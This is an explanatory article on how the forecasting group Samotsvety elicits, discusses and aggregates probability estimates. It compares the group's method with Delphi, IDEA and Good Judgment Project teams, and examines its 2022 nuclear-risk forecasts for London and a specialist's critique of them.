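# Samotsvety's procedure for group probability estimates: forecast, discuss, forecast again

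## Before Samotsvety: the Delphi method and the Good Judgment Project's teams

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters that publishes joint probability estimates, including estimates of the risks from nuclear war and advanced AI. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it around a forecasting-tournament team in 2020. In the procedure associated with the group, each member first writes down a probability alone (the first-round forecast). The members then share and debate their reasons, and each submits a final forecast. A formula combines the final forecasts into a single number, the aggregate. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, were already running a written version of this procedure in the early 1950s, and a US intelligence agency paid for large experiments on forecasting teams between 2011 and 2015. Most of the evidence on whether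 the debate helps comes from that earlier work.

### What discussion buys and what it costs

Suppose five people each estimate a probability, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the five is typically off by about 4.5 points, because the errors partly cancel. If the five talk first and pick up some of the same mistakes, less of the error cancels. For n people with a typical error of σ and a correlation ρ between any two people's errors, the squared error of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at 0.5, the average of the five is off by about 7.7 points, and adding more people with the same correlation can't bring that below 7.

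Discussion can still improve the group's estimate, because it may also make each person better informed. In this example, it does so only if it cuts the individual error from 10 points to under about 5.8. Whether real discussions achieve this is an empirical question. Dalkey (1969) noted in *The Delphi Method* that it is a tautology that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one member, and also at least as much misinformation.

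Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, list the benefits of working together as shared information, shared effort and the wish to do well in front of others. The drawbacks they list are loafing, groupthink and information cascades, in which people copy earlier speakers who may themselves have been copying. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has.

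Most of this literature compares forecasting methods using the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues use the original version, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" and so doubles these numbers to 0.02 and 1.62, on a scale from 0 to 2. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. On the doubled scale, someone who believes 90% has an expected score of 0.18 if they report 90% and 0.20 if they report 100%.

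### The Delphi method

RAND dealt with this problem by letting experts influence each other only in writing. A coordinator sends every panel member the same question, and each answers without knowing who the others are or what they think. The coordinator then summarises the answers, usually as the median (the middle answer) and the two quartiles (which mark off the middle half). The panel sees this summary and answers again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half is invited to defend or reconsider it. After the last round, the coordinator takes a statistical summary, typically the median, as the group's answer, even if some members disagree with it.

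Each feature addresses a fault Dalkey saw in ordinary meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of whoever talks most, since people's readiness to speak has very little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback removes talk that serves someone's interests rather than the question. The statistical summary eases the pressure to conform, because a dissenter's estimate still counts in the final result. Some of that pressure remains in Helmer-Hirschberg's version, where only outliers have to justify their estimates, so the easiest choice for a tired panellist is to move towards the middle.

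In the founding Delphi experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. RAND kept the study secret for about a decade. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then described it publicly and presented the method as a way to get the "most reliable opinion consensus" from a panel.

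"Reliable" overstates the result. The experiment could show that opinions converged, but not whether they converged on the right number of bombs, which nobody knew then or later. When seven people move towards the median, their range narrows however accurate the median is.

That gap led RAND to run experiments in 1968 on questions with known answers. The subjects, mostly students from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered almanac questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The answers converged in the second round, and the group's median more often than not moved closer to the truth, though Dalkey notes that the gain was small. He also found that the medians were further from the truth than random error would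 explain, because the subjects shared a bias that averaging does not remove.

Two of these experiments compared Delphi with live discussion. In one, ten graduate students in two groups of five alternated between the two methods over twenty questions. The questionnaire median was closer on 13 questions and the consensus from discussion on 7, which is not a statistically significant difference. The other experiment is closer to Samotsvety's procedure, because its 23 subjects gave individual estimates after talking instead of agreeing on one answer. Seeing the group's median and quartiles improved the group's estimate on 8 of 20 questions and worsened it on 4. Discussion in twos and threes then improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. Dalkey concluded that discussion more often than not degrades group estimates, but the safer reading of these figures is that it did not help overall. Almanac questions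 also leave little to discuss, since the students could look nothing up and had few facts to share.

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the controlled studies and found that Delphi groups beat statistical groups (simple combinations of separate estimates) in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary interacting groups, Delphi won five, lost one and tied two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having some structure. These counts don't show how large the wins were. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original in its panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback they get, so the results may not apply to panels of specialists. They suspect the results understate what a well-run Delphi could do.

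### IDEA: talk, then answer privately

Delphi allows little conversation between participants. A more recent method, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), has them talk between two rounds of private estimates, which makes it the closest published relative of the Samotsvety procedure. As *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, Wintle and colleagues, 2016) describes it, participants research the background of a question, predict the outcome and discuss their reasoning with the others. They then make a second estimate, privately and anonymously, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically.

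The details vary with the setting. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming and colleagues (2018) asked experts in natural resource management for a best estimate with upper and lower bounds in both rounds. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run trials on rare diseases, recommends showing the first-round estimates as anonymous plots before anyone speaks, so that seniority and reputation have less influence. Participants then start the discussion knowing how much the estimates differ but not who gave each one, unlike in a meeting where the most senior person gives a number first.

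IDEA had its main trial in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to predict hundreds of political, economic and military events, and University of Melbourne researchers ran IDEA groups for one of the teams. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea et al., 2021) describes how participants gave probabilities with justifications, shared sources and rated the quality of what others had shared, first by email and later on an online platform. The method did well against a plain average of probabilities and against a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs.

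The IDEA groups beat a plain average, but they also did research and shared material, so that result doesn't show whether the discussion itself helped. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* provides a more direct test by comparing first-round and second-round estimates of geopolitical events. The forecasters became less independent after communicating, but the loss was "relatively modest", and better group accuracy made up for it. In the terms of the five-person example, ρ rose a little and σ fell by more. This is the best direct evidence for forecasting a second time, and it comes from questions that typically resolved within a year.

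### Solo forecasters and teams in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the IARPA tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and, unusually for a competitor, ran randomised experiments on them during the tournament.

In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to work in one of three ways (a further group traded in a prediction market). Some worked alone. A "crowd-belief" group also worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed. The rest joined teams of up to 25 that met on a website, where members could post reasons, criticise each other's and share news articles. Team members could mention their own forecasts, but the site did not systematically display everyone's numbers. Each person still forecast individually. In remarks carried by Medical Xpress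 (2015), Mellers stressed that teams could talk things over "but still submit anonymous forecasts", and called this a kind of teamwork that protects dissent. Across these groups, a randomly chosen share of forecasters took a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning.

In the second year, the researchers compared solo and team work again, with teams of up to 15. They also put the 60 best performers of the first year, the "superforecasters", into five elite teams of twelve. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, grouped by when people made the forecast, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

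| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, solo, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, crowd-belief, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, solo, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, solo, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
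| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members did better than solo forecasters in every period of both years, and across the whole first year people who saw only the distribution of forecasts scored in between. In the middle weeks the untrained teams' scores were about 18% lower than the solo forecasters'. In the last week the gap grew to 29% in the first year and 38% in the second. This would make sense if much of what teammates do is pass on news, because one article can nearly settle a question that is about to close. Early on there is less news to pass on, and in the first week of second-year questions trained teams led trained solo forecasters by just 0.02. The early results in the first column are therefore the most relevant to forecasts about events years away.

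These are also scores for individuals. Averaging a group's forecasts already cancels out errors, so the relevant comparison is between the average forecast of people who talked and that of people who did not. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, collected the project leaders' own summary figures. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, which he takes to mean a Brier score 23% lower, but teams of ordinary forecasters beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by only about 10%. The second figure is more relevant here.

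It is hard to say what produced the gain. Team members received extra training in how to explain forecasts and criticise them constructively, and they saw a leader board of team scores that solo forecasters did not have, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of discussion. Within teams, people who commented more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), but this may be because keen forecasters comment more. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, a study of the conversations in forecasting teams, found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities, but these correlations may not be causal either. The elite teams' high scores are even weaker evidence about discussion, because their members were selected for being good forecasters and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

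Team members could also go wrong together by all accepting the same sensible argument. One question in 2011 was whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse than untrained people forecasting alone, with average scores of 1.44 and 1.31, roughly what steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned. This is only one question, and a low forecast was not unreasonable.

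### The challenge to the team result

Ten years later, a separate research group, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), reanalysed the GJP's data in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* and reached a different conclusion. GJP forecasters could choose which questions to answer and could answer at any time before a question closed, so someone could score well without special foresight by picking easy questions and waiting until the outcome was nearly clear. To account for this, the researchers fitted models from item response theory, a framework that estimates a person's underlying ability from the pattern of their choices. In the best-fitting models, which accounted for such extraneous variables, the effects of teams and training on ability shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed.

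Mellers and colleagues had tried to address the problem in 2014. For their main comparison, they standardised scores within each question, which removes much of the advantage of picking easy ones. The team effect also held when they controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. The dispute is therefore partly about which statistical model properly accounts for question choice and timing, and partly about what counts as skill. In her reply, *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers argues that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills an accurate forecaster needs, and that a model that removes their effects leaves out part of what it should measure. She proposes a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers every question within the same period. Wharton's Mack Institute lists it as a funded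 research proposal.

Mellers has a point if the reader is an intelligence agency that wants good forecasts by whatever means, but Hauenstein and colleagues ask the more useful question for a group like Samotsvety. When a handful of people answer the same question in the same few days, nobody can gain by choosing an easier question or waiting for news. If the GJP teams' advantage came from doing those things, it would not carry over to such a group. Until somebody runs the joint experiment, the GJP's team result is decent evidence that collaboration helped under the tournament's rules, but weaker evidence that discussion improves a forecast made at a fixed moment.

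### Seeing numbers and hearing reasons

Two experiments seem to contradict each other on whether people estimate better as a group after learning each other's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, had 144 people answer factual questions five times each. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all of the answers, and a control group saw nothing. Those who saw other people's answers converged and grew more confident, but the crowd's collective error did not improve. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked 5,180 people in a live audience questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then debated in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups'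 agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial individual answers.

Both can be right, because participants in the two studies shared different things with each other. Lorenz's subjects saw only numbers, so they knew where the crowd stood but couldn't judge whether it was wrong, and the natural response was to drift towards it. Navajas's groups could ask how somebody had arrived at an answer and discard answers that had no basis. The GJP's crowd-belief forecasters also saw only numbers. They were individually more accurate than forecasters who worked alone, which is consistent with this explanation because a person can improve by moving towards the average even if the average doesn't change.

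The second difference is that Navajas's groups of five did not talk to one another. Each group could argue itself into a different mistake, so averaging across groups cancelled some of the error. A single forecasting group that debates a question and then averages its members' final numbers gets the benefit of discussion, but has no other group's estimate to help cancel the errors its members now share.

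## How Samotsvety forecasts and combines its numbers

Samotsvety's three founders entered a tournament in 2020 on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting platform that a Georgetown University think tank set up. They named their team after a Soviet-era band and won that season and the next. The platform has since changed its name to INFER and then to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

The group grew by adding other forecasters with strong records. Samotsvety's track-record page lists sixteen members, including a former public health doctor, a philosopher, a finance professional and several students. Half are superforecasters. Twelve give their Brier scores from Good Judgment Open, the public site of the company that grew out of the GJP, and each score is between 18% and 37% lower than the median it is compared with. These gaps may somewhat overstate the members' skill, since people on the site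 choose which questions to answer. Lifland has acknowledged that he sometimes picked questions where the crowd looked badly wrong, after tips from other forecasters.

Some recruits came through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and pays unusual attention to catastrophic risks. People in the same circles tend to read the same arguments, so their errors may be correlated before they discuss a question.

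### The evidence for each step

The founders describe the full cycle most clearly in advice to a client, the lending company Upstart. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote for Upstart in October 2021, suggests a variant of Delphi in which participants reveal their initial predictions, explain their reasons in equal amounts of time, and then update. The organiser records both sets of numbers. Equal speaking time, like the anonymity in RAND's Delphi, limits the influence of whoever talks most. The report also offers a slower version in which everyone writes down numbers and reasons anonymously.

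The founders recommended this procedure to a company, which doesn't establish that Samotsvety follows it itself. The evidence for the group's own practice is scattered across its write-ups and a few first-hand accounts, and is much stronger for some steps than for others.

Before anyone can forecast, someone has to turn a vague worry into a question with a definite answer. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of asking who will control the US Senate after an election. The question doesn't specify who has control if the seats split evenly and the vice president breaks ties, or how to count independents who side with a party. Forecasters who read it differently will give different numbers even if they agree about the politics. Samotsvety's published questions are more careful, with a stated event and period, but they still have gaps. In its October 2022 nuclear-risk update, Samotsvety (2022)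 asked for the chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine, and then for the chance of a strike on London if the conflict expanded to NATO. A nuclear strike on Belarus would count as "beyond Ukraine" but would not involve NATO territory.

Next, each person makes a first-round forecast. This records what they think before the others influence them, and shows the group where it disagrees. The best account of this step comes from Dylan Matthews, a journalist who sat in on a meeting for a February 2024 article in Vox. The blog (Roughly) Daily reprints the scene in *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it’s about the future*. Everyone on the call estimated the probability that China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030. Chinmay Ingalagavi said 8%, and Sempere, who was leading the session, agreed. Others said 17%, 15–20% and 24%. Matthews had arrived at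 5% from a quick look at past military clashes, and wrote that it felt "embarrassingly low".

So members state their numbers openly, at least in some meetings. It is unclear from the scene whether they had written them down before hearing one another. If they hadn't, only the first speaker's forecast was fully independent. Matthews's embarrassment also illustrates why Delphi uses anonymity, although a visiting journalist presumably feels such embarrassment more than a member who argues with the group every Saturday.

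Samotsvety's written rationales, unlike those in Delphi, were a response to reader feedback on an earlier forecast. In October 2022 the group asked members for their core reasons and printed lightly edited comments under each question. The comments let outsiders judge how much thought lies behind a number. It is less clear whether members read each other's comments before settling on their own forecasts, but they did have some discussion, since one member refers to possibilities that "other forecasters discussed", such as a test explosion or a strike on a small island.

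There is good evidence that members argue. They talk on Slack between the Saturday meetings. INFER's profile of Sempere, quoted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, describes the three founders meeting regularly to look at questions from different angles. For its 2022 forecast of AI risk, the group spent a few weekly meetings going through a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith section by section, though members who were short of time may have only skimmed it or watched a presentation (Samotsvety, 2022).

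Much of the arguing is about how to split a question up, and the group could not find these disagreements by exchanging only final percentages. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman, a member of the group, writes that forecasters may agree on the probability of each component and still disagree on how to combine the components. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 16.1% using Carlsmith's six steps, but at 1.7% using a decomposition by another member, Jonathan Mann. She advises trying several decompositions, averaging them with more weight on the sensible ones, and then relying on intuition. The same kind of dispute came up in March 2022. *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022) reports that some members wanted to estimate the chance of a direct clash between Russia and NATO before the chance of nuclear war, while others preferred to divide the later steps more finely.

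There is less evidence for the second round of forecasting than for the other steps. The October 2022 update gives one list of probabilities per question, so readers can't tell whether these are second forecasts, first forecasts that members chose not to change, or the only forecasts they made. The members had not reached a consensus. Their estimates of the chance of a strike on London within a month of nuclear war reaching NATO ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%.

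### How it differs from the older methods

| | Delphi | IDEA | GJP teams | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Members don't know who else is on the panel | Second estimates are private | Members talk, but submit forecasts anonymously | Members know each other and may state numbers aloud |
| Feedback | Summary of answers, sometimes with reasons | First estimates and live discussion | Comments, articles and some forecasts | Numbers, reasons and live discussion |
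| Agreement | Not required, but outliers may have to explain themselves | Not required | Not required | Not required, but some formulas drop outliers |
| Selection | Subject experts | Experts or volunteers | Volunteers, with the best in elite teams | Forecasting record and personal contacts |

Samotsvety gives up most of the older methods' protections against social pressure. It keeps the most important one, which is that members don't have to agree on an answer. A member who loses an argument can still submit their original number, though they do so among friends and after hearing the numbers of better-known forecasters.

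This affects strong forecasters too. Ingalagavi told Hickman about an INFER question on whether Myanmar would hold elections in 2023. After news of new election rules and voting machines, the crowd's forecast rose from 35% to 58% in less than a month, then fell to roughly zero by December. He said that when everyone around him makes large updates, he forgets how much of the news he had already allowed for: "I get caught up with everyone else." That happened on a public platform among people who mostly didn't know each other, and the influence of other forecasters is unlikely to be weaker in a small group.

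The closest precedent for Samotsvety's membership is the GJP's elite teams. Samotsvety is only slightly larger than one of these teams and chose its members in a similar way. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* quotes Mellers calling the teams' creation "our best, strongest intervention". Their members corrected each other's mistakes in chat rooms and kept each other motivated. Unlike Samotsvety, the GJP then extremised its combined forecasts, pushing them towards 0% or 100%, as Kokotajlo describes. The usual reason is that people who each hold a different piece of the evidence are each too cautious, and so is their average. That reason is weaker after a long discussion, because members have already shared much of their evidence.

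### The geometric mean of odds

Samotsvety's usual formula works with odds instead of probabilities. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ, each forecast has odds oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The geometric mean of the odds is

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the aggregate is G/(1 + G). Taking the ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

One argument for the formula is that it treats an event and its opposite alike. Suppose two people put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. Their odds are 4 and 99, the geometric mean is 19.9, and the aggregate is 95.2%. Applied to their chances of no rain, 20% and 1%, the formula gives 4.8%, so the two results add up to 100%. A geometric mean of the raw probabilities gives 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only about 93.5%.

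The geometric mean of odds is also more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. A plain average barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, although the second forecaster thinks the event is about a hundred times less likely. Supporters add that the geometric mean of odds has outperformed the plain average on large sets of resolved questions. That is useful evidence, but those comparisons did not focus on questions where forecasters disagree widely, which is where the choice of formula matters.

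There is also a good case against the geometric mean of odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, but if there is an even chance that each expert is right, the probability of the event is the plain average, 5.5%. Critics also object that a single forecast of 0% makes the aggregate zero, whatever everyone else believes. The plain average has a milder version of this fault, since it can't fall below 10% if one person in ten says 100%.

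Which formula is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. Odds are the natural scale for combining separate pieces of evidence, because under Bayes' rule each new piece multiplies the odds. After a discussion, though, forecasters have heard much of the same evidence and may still disagree about which picture of the world is correct. That looks more like the case of the two experts, which favours the plain average. When forecasts differ but are all below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is lower than the plain average, so it makes unlikely catastrophes look less likely.

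### Seven forecasts, five answers

In October 2022 seven members estimated the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month.

| Forecast | 27% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.370 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

Samotsvety first trimmed the list, dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, 27% and 0.1%. The odds of the remaining five multiply to about 0.00000055. The fifth root of that is 0.056, and 0.056/1.056 gives the published aggregate of 5.3%. (The write-up speaks loosely of a geometric mean of "the samples", but the published decimals match the odds version and not a geometric mean of the probabilities.)

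Other reasonable formulas give different answers from the same seven people:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.2% |
| Median | 7.0% |
| Plain average after trimming | 6.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds after trimming | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, all seven | 4.0% |

The highest result is twice the lowest. Trimming removes one forecast from each end, but it raised the estimate by about a third because the 0.1% forecast was much further from the others on the odds scale than the 27% forecast was. The odds for 0.1% were about 56 times lower than the mean of the middle five, while the odds for 27% were less than 7 times higher.

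Sempere thought that removing the extremes did a good job of filtering out the least accurate forecasts. It also keeps very small numbers from pulling the aggregate down too far. When members estimated the chance of a nuclear strike on London that October, one answered one in 100 million. The geometric mean of odds was 0.066% with the extremes removed, but would have been 0.02% with all seven forecasts included. Few people can tell a probability of one in 100 million from one in a million, so it makes little sense for a guess at that scale to cut the group's estimate by more than two thirds.

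But an extreme forecast isn't necessarily careless. The person at 27% may have noticed something the others missed, and nobody had a record of past cases to check this against. Trimming removes the highest and lowest of the seven forecasts, 27% and 0.1%, so how far they were from the others doesn't affect the result. Dalkey wanted a dissenter's estimate to count in the result, and under trimming it counts only weakly, by affecting which other forecasts are removed. In the October write-up's example, the trimmed geometric mean of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 is 10. Without the 0.1, trimming would have removed the 1 instead, and the result would have been 31.6.

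Samotsvety corrected the October estimates within days after finding an error in how it had combined the forecasts. It also said that it was working on adding more forecasters because, with so few, the results were very sensitive to each one.

The rule has also changed between forecasts. In March 2022 Samotsvety (2022) adopted the trimmed version "for now" because the outliers were so extreme. It trimmed again that October. Its AI forecast of January 2023 showed a plain mean first, and in October 2024 it left the extremes in. Each choice is defensible, but choosing a formula after seeing the forecasts gives a group some control over the result. Samotsvety reduced this problem in October 2022 by publishing all seven numbers, so readers can apply whichever formula they prefer. None of these versions gives more weight to members with better records. Yagudin and colleagues had suggested such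 weighting to Upstart, using a simulated betting market in which accurate forecasters build up larger budgets and so count for more.

### What the track record can test

On CSET-Foretell, Samotsvety had a relative score of −0.912 in the 2020 season, compared with −0.062 for the second-best team. In 2021 it scored −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a team of "Pro Forecasters".

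These are relative Brier scores, which compare a forecaster with others on the same question. Zero means the forecaster did as well as the others, and a negative score means they did better. Lifland's profile at the RAND Forecasting Initiative shows the typical size of a score on one question. He scored −0.13 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022, and almost exactly zero on whether Chinese forces would fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea. Two Brier scores can't differ by more than 2 on a single question, so −3.259 must be a total over many questions. A team that beats the crowd can lower its total by answering more questions, so the total reflects effort as well as accuracy.

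It also means that ratios between teams' scores are not very informative. Samotsvety's home page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander relaying a description of the team as "around twice as good as the next-best team". By that reasoning, the 2020 team was fifteen times as good as its nearest rival, but only because the rival's score was close to zero.

The wins are still impressive, and the group has other good results. Matthews reported that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history were all members of Samotsvety, and that the gap between them and fifth place was larger than the gap between fifth and tenth. *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) put Samotsvety at about the 98th percentile in a later contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. A high place on another site, Insight Prediction, is weaker evidence of skill because, by the group's own account, it came from one large bet on the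 Russian invasion of Ukraine.

These results can't show how much the discussions help. Members were good forecasters before they joined, they share research and arguments, and combining several people's numbers improves accuracy even if they never speak. A team's success may reflect any mixture of these. The individual rankings score each person's own forecasts, so they don't test the group's formula. The 2020 result also doesn't show that the team forecast better than its members did individually. The group's summary ranks the three founders fifth, sixth and seventh individually that year, but three very good forecasters can easily beat a team that has one excellent member and several mediocre ones.

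To measure the effect of discussion, Samotsvety would have to record first-round forecasts, combine them with the same formula as the final ones, and score both aggregates once the questions resolve. Its founders recommended that Upstart record both rounds, but the group has published no such comparison of its own. Until it does, recruitment is the most likely explanation for much of its success. Yagudin and colleagues note that the most notable jump in accuracy in superforecasting research came from spotting talent.

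## The nuclear-risk forecasts of March and October 2022

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in the effective altruism movement were wondering whether to leave London. To help them decide, Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk that someone who stayed would die in a nuclear explosion there within a month. Five members of the group and three outsiders with good track records gave forecasts between 6 and 10 March. Their combined estimate was 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death.

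### The March forecast

The forecasters split the question into four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened. They gave a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within the month, and an 18% chance that a weapon would then hit London. They thought a well-informed resident had a 25% chance of failing to leave in time, and that 78% of the people still in central London would die. Multiplying the steps gives

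0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%, or about 24 micromorts.

For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about 10 hours of life. The group judged that the lost work and hassle of moving out would outweigh this, so it did not recommend leaving.

The 24-micromort estimate leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts. With all eight included, the aggregate is 3.1 micromorts, so leaving those two out raised the estimate almost eightfold. The eight forecasts ranged from 112.5 micromorts down to 0.0001, which is one chance in ten billion. The advice to stay was the same with either aggregate.

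No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so the first step had no obvious starting point. Sempere used Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the yearly chance of something that hasn't happened in n years at 1/(n + 2). Counting 69 years from 1953 gives 1/71 a year, or about 0.12% a month. He thinks the rule tends to overestimate, so he halved this to 0.06%. Lifland started from 0.1% a year and multiplied by ten because of the invasion, which gives about 0.08% a month. The results are close, but Sempere's baseline is seven times higher than Lifland's, and he didn't increase it for the invasion.

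In the comments under Samotsvety's post, a reader objected that most of the risk of nuclear war falls in a few crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and guessed that the estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. Yagudin replied that a long-run average already includes the crises. If a forecaster would have given a crisis like this one a 10% chance beforehand, the risk during it can be at most ten times the average, because otherwise this scenario alone would contribute more than the whole average. A hundredfold increase would make sense only if the forecaster had given the crisis a chance of less than 1%. The reader accepted this and lowered the guess. The argument is good, but it only limits how far the risk can rise above the average, which was still a guess.

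Lifland had said there was about a 25% chance that the group's number was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Another reader calculated that these beliefs implied a probability nearly eight times the published one (0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.75). Lifland agreed that the group should perhaps have reported this kind of average instead of its best guess. After reading Yagudin's argument, he lowered the two probabilities to about 10% and 0.5%, and thought the group's estimate should roughly double.

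Less is on record about the discussion before the forecast than about the public discussion after it. The forecasters met, and Lifland described them as reasoning independently "to some extent". Sempere gave London only a 5% chance of being hit because he thought missile defences might stop an attack, and he recalled moving up a bit when the others pushed back. The write-up does not include first-round forecasts. When a reader later explained how limited those defences are, Sempere moved to 8–10%. The group's estimate stayed at 18% because his forecast had been the lowest for that step and the group had already trimmed it.

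The group also compared its result with outside estimates, all of which were higher. Jacob Hilton, whose earlier analysis supplied the question and its steps, gave an estimate about ten times higher. Daniel Filan estimated roughly 100 micromorts in a separate write-up, although he was also one of the eight forecasters. Clay Graubard, a forecaster who had followed the war more closely, gave a 3% chance of nuclear escalation in Ukraine and a 55% chance (range 10% to 90%) that it would then reach NATO. The group converted these figures to a 1.3% annual chance of nuclear war between Russia and NATO, which it considered in line with its own 0.8%.

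### A nuclear specialist's objections

The most detailed criticism came from J. Peter Scoblic, a fellow at the think tank New America who had worked on the approval of the New START arms treaty in the US Senate. Josh Rosenberg, of Tetlock's research team, edited the criticism. Scoblic estimated the risk at about 370 micromorts, 15 times the group's estimate.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
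|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| A weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| An informed resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of people in central London who die | 78% | 78% | 1 |

For the first row, he began with a conventional war between Russia and NATO, which he thought would almost certainly come before a nuclear one. He gave it a 5% chance within a year and a 25% chance of turning nuclear, which makes 1.25% a year. The two sides have a long history of approaching and avoiding direct conflict, so forecasters have something to compare a conventional war with. Some of the group's own forecasters had also wanted to start there. (The October write-up by Samotsvety gives Scoblic's figure for a nuclear exchange as 5% a month, but in his own post 5% is the chance of a conventional war within a year.)

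Scoblic's main objection was to the group's 18% probability that London would be hit if Russia and NATO used nuclear weapons against each other. This implies an 82% chance that London would escape. Strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone can control escalation once nuclear weapons have been used, and there is little data to settle it. The group had reasoned that an attack on London would mean targeting huge numbers of civilians and would invite stronger retaliation. Scoblic answered that Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers". He also followed the group's link for the "new de-escalation methods" it had given as a reason for a low baseline. The link led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. Several arms control treaties had also collapsed in recent years.

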